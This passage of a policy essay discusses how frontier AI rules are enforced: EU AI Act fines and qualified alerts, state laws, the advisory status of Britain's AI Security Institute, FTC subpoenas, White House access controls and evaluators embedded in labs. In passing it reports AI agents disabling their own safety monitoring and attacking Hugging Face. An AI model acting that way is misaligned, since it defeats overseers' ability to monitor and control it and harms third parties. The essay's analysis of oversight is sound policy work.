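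The state laws mainly make disclosure compulsory. A company covered by SB 53 has to publish a safety framework, and California can penalise it for breaking that framework. Illinois went further by requiring audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. Illinois was the first state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

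The EU's maximum fines are much larger than New York's. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and its law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of revenue.

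Even the European fine may be too small to stop a race. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each gained £5 billion more by pressing on with a risky model than by holding back. A fine of 3% of turnover reaches £5 billion only if turnover is at least about £167 billion. For decisions of that size, the Commission's power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent, because the company would lose the European sales it was competing for.

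The only known enforcement of the EU rules so far has been requests for information. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it got its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most dangerous category, got additional questions about their safety duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. None of these laws is old enough to show whether its penalties change what companies do.

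### How good are the objections to enforcement?

Critics of regulation often argue that officials don't understand the technology well enough to regulate it. The EU's staffing gives this some support, since its unit for checking frontier models had only 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no powers. In February 2026, British regulators told a parliamentary committee that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, none dedicated to it.

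But a government can hire expertise or borrow it from an institute. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, thought the Office had "done its homework" before sending its questions. The unit's 36 people may also be enough for an industry with so few companies. If it had 12 developers to watch, it would have three people for each. OSHA deters violations even though it inspects very few workplaces.

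A British regulator would also have to deal with companies based abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Most are developed outside Europe's jurisdiction too, but the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell to Europeans. Britain could do the same, but its market is smaller, so companies would lose less by leaving. If a rule cost £50 million a year, a developer that makes £300 million a year in Britain would probably comply, but one that makes £30 million might leave.

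This approach works worst for open-weight models. A Chinese company that gives its model away has little revenue to lose in Britain, and British users can download the weights from a foreign website whatever British law requires. The jurisdiction problem is serious for these models, but it is a poor reason to exempt American companies with many British customers.

Critics are right that laws are slow. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission's powers over these models began only two years later. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a rate that would mean roughly 34-fold growth in two years. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, to December 2027.

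The effect of the delay depends on what the law contains. A statute that names a particular test or an amount of computing power may soon be out of date, but a power to demand access to models or a duty to report serious incidents applies just as well to next year's models. Legislators can put these lasting provisions in the statute and leave the choice of tests to an institute, which can change the tests every month if necessary.

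The last common objection is that companies will be less candid with a body that can punish them, and there is good reason to believe this. If AISI could have issued fines, OpenAI's lawyers might have objected to lending it models with some protections removed. Araujo and colleagues also thought that having no regulatory powers had helped the first institutes.

Still, companies' voluntary cooperation has been incomplete from the beginning. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 MPs found the new institute could not get some developers' models before release, and called on the next government to name any company that had refused. The NTSB can subpoena evidence but can't fine anyone. An institute could likewise have a legal right to test models while a separate regulator handled penalties, which might secure both access and candour. Companies would still worry about what the institute passed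 on, so the law would have to specify which information the regulator could see.

### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

The best-known theory of how to combine the two comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, where regulators should resolve most cases. The levels above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, temporary suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once it cooperates.

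Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing everyone would antagonise companies willing to comply, while persuasion alone would let other companies exploit the regulator's patience. The power to escalate to severe penalties helps persuasion work, even if the regulator rarely uses it.

The middle steps matter too, because companies may not believe a threat that is too drastic. Suppose a safeguard costs £8 million, and the only penalty for refusing it is a ban that would cost the company £1 billion. If there is only a 0.5% chance that ministers would impose the ban, the expected penalty is £5 million and the company does better to refuse. A £20 million fine is a fiftieth of the size, but if a regulator imposes it half the time, the expected penalty is £10 million and the company does better to buy the safeguard.

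Britain has the base of the pyramid and hardly anything above it. AISI can try to persuade a developer, and publish its findings if that fails, but the next step is for Parliament to pass a new law. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes filling this gap by having a regulator enforce the promises companies have already made to manage risks, test models before release and tell the government how they have done so. Ayres and Braithwaite called a similar idea "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state makes them binding. SB 53 partly works this way.

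Ritchie argues that a single regulator for the models themselves could reduce the total burden of regulation, because the many businesses that use AI would otherwise each have to deal with the same fault. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lends some support to this. It found that large developers had too much freedom to pass legal liability to the businesses using their models, which are often less able to spot or prevent harm.

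Starting with persuasion makes less sense when nobody can undo the damage. A regulator can spend a month persuading a company to repair a filter, but if the company publishes a dangerous model's weights during that month, nobody can recall them. Rules for such releases would have to start higher up the pyramid, perhaps with a compulsory test.

### An expert warning that can start an investigation

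The AI Act gives independent scientists a formal way to prompt enforcement. If the scientific panel that advises the AI Office suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if the concern proves serious enough, order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

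Before it orders anything, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can accept the offer and make it legally binding. A company could quietly abandon a promise to AISI to repair a safeguard, but it could be fined for breaking one that the Commission had made binding.

The EU could use its legal powers to follow up British findings in this way. OpenAI had no duty to respond to AISI's September finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. But if the EU's panel found AISI's evidence convincing, it could cite that evidence in an alert, and the Commission could make OpenAI answer questions about it.

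The panel can only advise, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for not acting would make the panel's alerts harder to ignore. The panel also has to find out about a danger before it can warn anyone. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, 高 reported.

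### American inquiries after published incidents

The United States has no federal licensing law for frontier models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

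This gives published information a legal use. If a company tells customers that it monitors its agents closely, and an incident report shows that it didn't, the FTC can ask whether the claim was deceptive. An institute's test could be used the same way. The inquiry followed a series of published incidents, although that doesn't prove they caused it.

The FTC's power is a limited substitute for an AI law. A company that had promised nothing about the safety of its model would be harder to accuse of deception, so cautious companies might promise less. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop the practice, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks the order. It also investigates after the fact, so it can't do much about a launch planned for next week.

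Companies might also publish fewer incidents if doing so brings subpoenas. There is no clear sign of this yet. On 20 October, days after the FTC confirmed its inquiry, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). But outsiders can count only the incidents that companies disclose. Compulsory reporting would help, because a company could no longer avoid attention by staying silent.

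### Control without a licensing law

The White House has controlled the release of some models without a law requiring a licence. In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use certain frontier models. Anthropic had previously chosen who got its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), both lists of partners now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was "voluntary".

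The government had banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models a month earlier, so companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse the administration's request. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the administration could ask politely because companies had just seen it impose a severe penalty.

This arrangement let the White House change who got the models within weeks, when Congress could have spent years on a licensing law. But a licensing law would normally set the standard companies had to meet, a time limit for decisions and a way to appeal. Under the informal system, a hospital that is refused access to a model may not know who decided or why. The government can also use its influence for purposes other than safety, and the public has no way to tell. For an ally such as Britain, the main effect in September was that AISI temporarily lost early access.

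### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to its own employees' access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

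Embedded evaluators could help oversee how companies use models internally, which publication does least to address. An institute that borrows a finished model for a few weeks doesn't see how the company used it in the preceding months, or whether staff read the alarms from its monitoring system. An evaluator based at the company might see both. Burnham seems to like the idea. On 30 November he told MPs that the independent experts he wants to check developers could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript that the business committee's chair published (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

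Bank examiners have legal authority that outside AI evaluators lack, so comparing the two overstates the evaluators' power. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

Byrne told Burnham at the same hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot" of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Readers can't judge whether the redactions were justified because they can't see what is missing. The evaluator could state how many passages the company removed, give the reason for each, and say whether its conclusions still make sense without them. A government institute could also read the full version and publish its opinion of the redactions.

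### Designing a body that only advises

A government might have good reasons to keep its institute advisory, including candour and speed, but it could still give the institute firmer legal support. The NTSB, another advisory body, is a useful comparison. In the table below, a feature scores 2 if the law guarantees it, 1 if the law partly protects it, and 0 if the law does not protect it.

| Feature | AISI | CAISSI | NTSB |
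|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access to evidence | 0: voluntary agreements | 0: voluntary agreements | 2: can issue subpoenas |
| Duty to publish | 0: decides case by case | 0: officials paused its reports | 2: must publish its investigation reports |
| Duty to respond to its advice | 0: none | 0: none | 1: binds the transportation secretary but not companies |
| Protected funding | 1: planned to 2029/30, but not by law | 0: annual, up to $10m | 0: annual |
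| Protected leadership | 0: no fixed terms in law | 0: lost two directors in 2026 | 1: fixed terms, but the president removed a member in 2025 |
| **Total out of 10** | **1** | **0** | **6** |

The totals measure legal protection, so they are a poor guide to performance. AISI has published much more about American models in 2026 than CAISI has, though it scores only one point higher. The NTSB scores six points, yet it waited decades for positive train control. These features help a body investigate and publish its findings, but someone else still has to act on them.

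A legal right of access to models would make the biggest difference to AISI. Parliament could require any company selling a frontier model in Britain to give it to AISI a fixed number of weeks before launch, and a court or regulator would penalize companies that didn't. AISI still could not stop a launch. The law would need to cover versions with the filters switched off. It would also put companies in a difficult position if Washington again asked them to wait, so Britain would also need an agreement with the American government.

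A duty to publish should set deadlines. AISI could announce each model it starts testing and publish at least a short result within, say, 30 days of the model's launch, leaving out hazardous details. If a company needed longer to repair a fault, AISI could announce the delay and limit its length. An independent reviewer could check anything AISI withheld. A missing report would then mean that AISI was late or had broken the rules.

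The duty to respond could be modelled on Parliament's select committees, which can't give ministers orders, but the government is expected to reply to their reports within two months. *Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, should therefore get a reply by about 18 January 2027. AISI's directors, whose letter reached the prime minister 11 days after that report came out, can't rely on the same custom. A law could require ministers to answer AISI's most serious warnings, and developers to say which of its recommendations they accept and why they reject any others.

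Protecting money is harder, as the American centre shows. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for six years, twice the centre's current funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many leading technical experts the centre could hire.

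The bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The bill would raise CAISSI's score for funding from 0 to 1 at best. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still tell it to stop publishing unless the law also required it to publish.

Fixed terms for directors would make it harder for ministers to replace one after an unwelcome finding. Directors also need rules about their other jobs. In the September letter to the AI minister, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a British research funding agency, while working for Anthropic. A director of an AI institute who did the same would be making decisions about models sold by their other employer.

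Ministers could adopt some of this without legislation by promising, in a published agreement, to answer AISI's warnings within two months and to let it keep to a timetable. But a later minister could cancel the agreement as easily as American officials paused the centre's reports, whereas repealing an Act of Parliament would require a vote.
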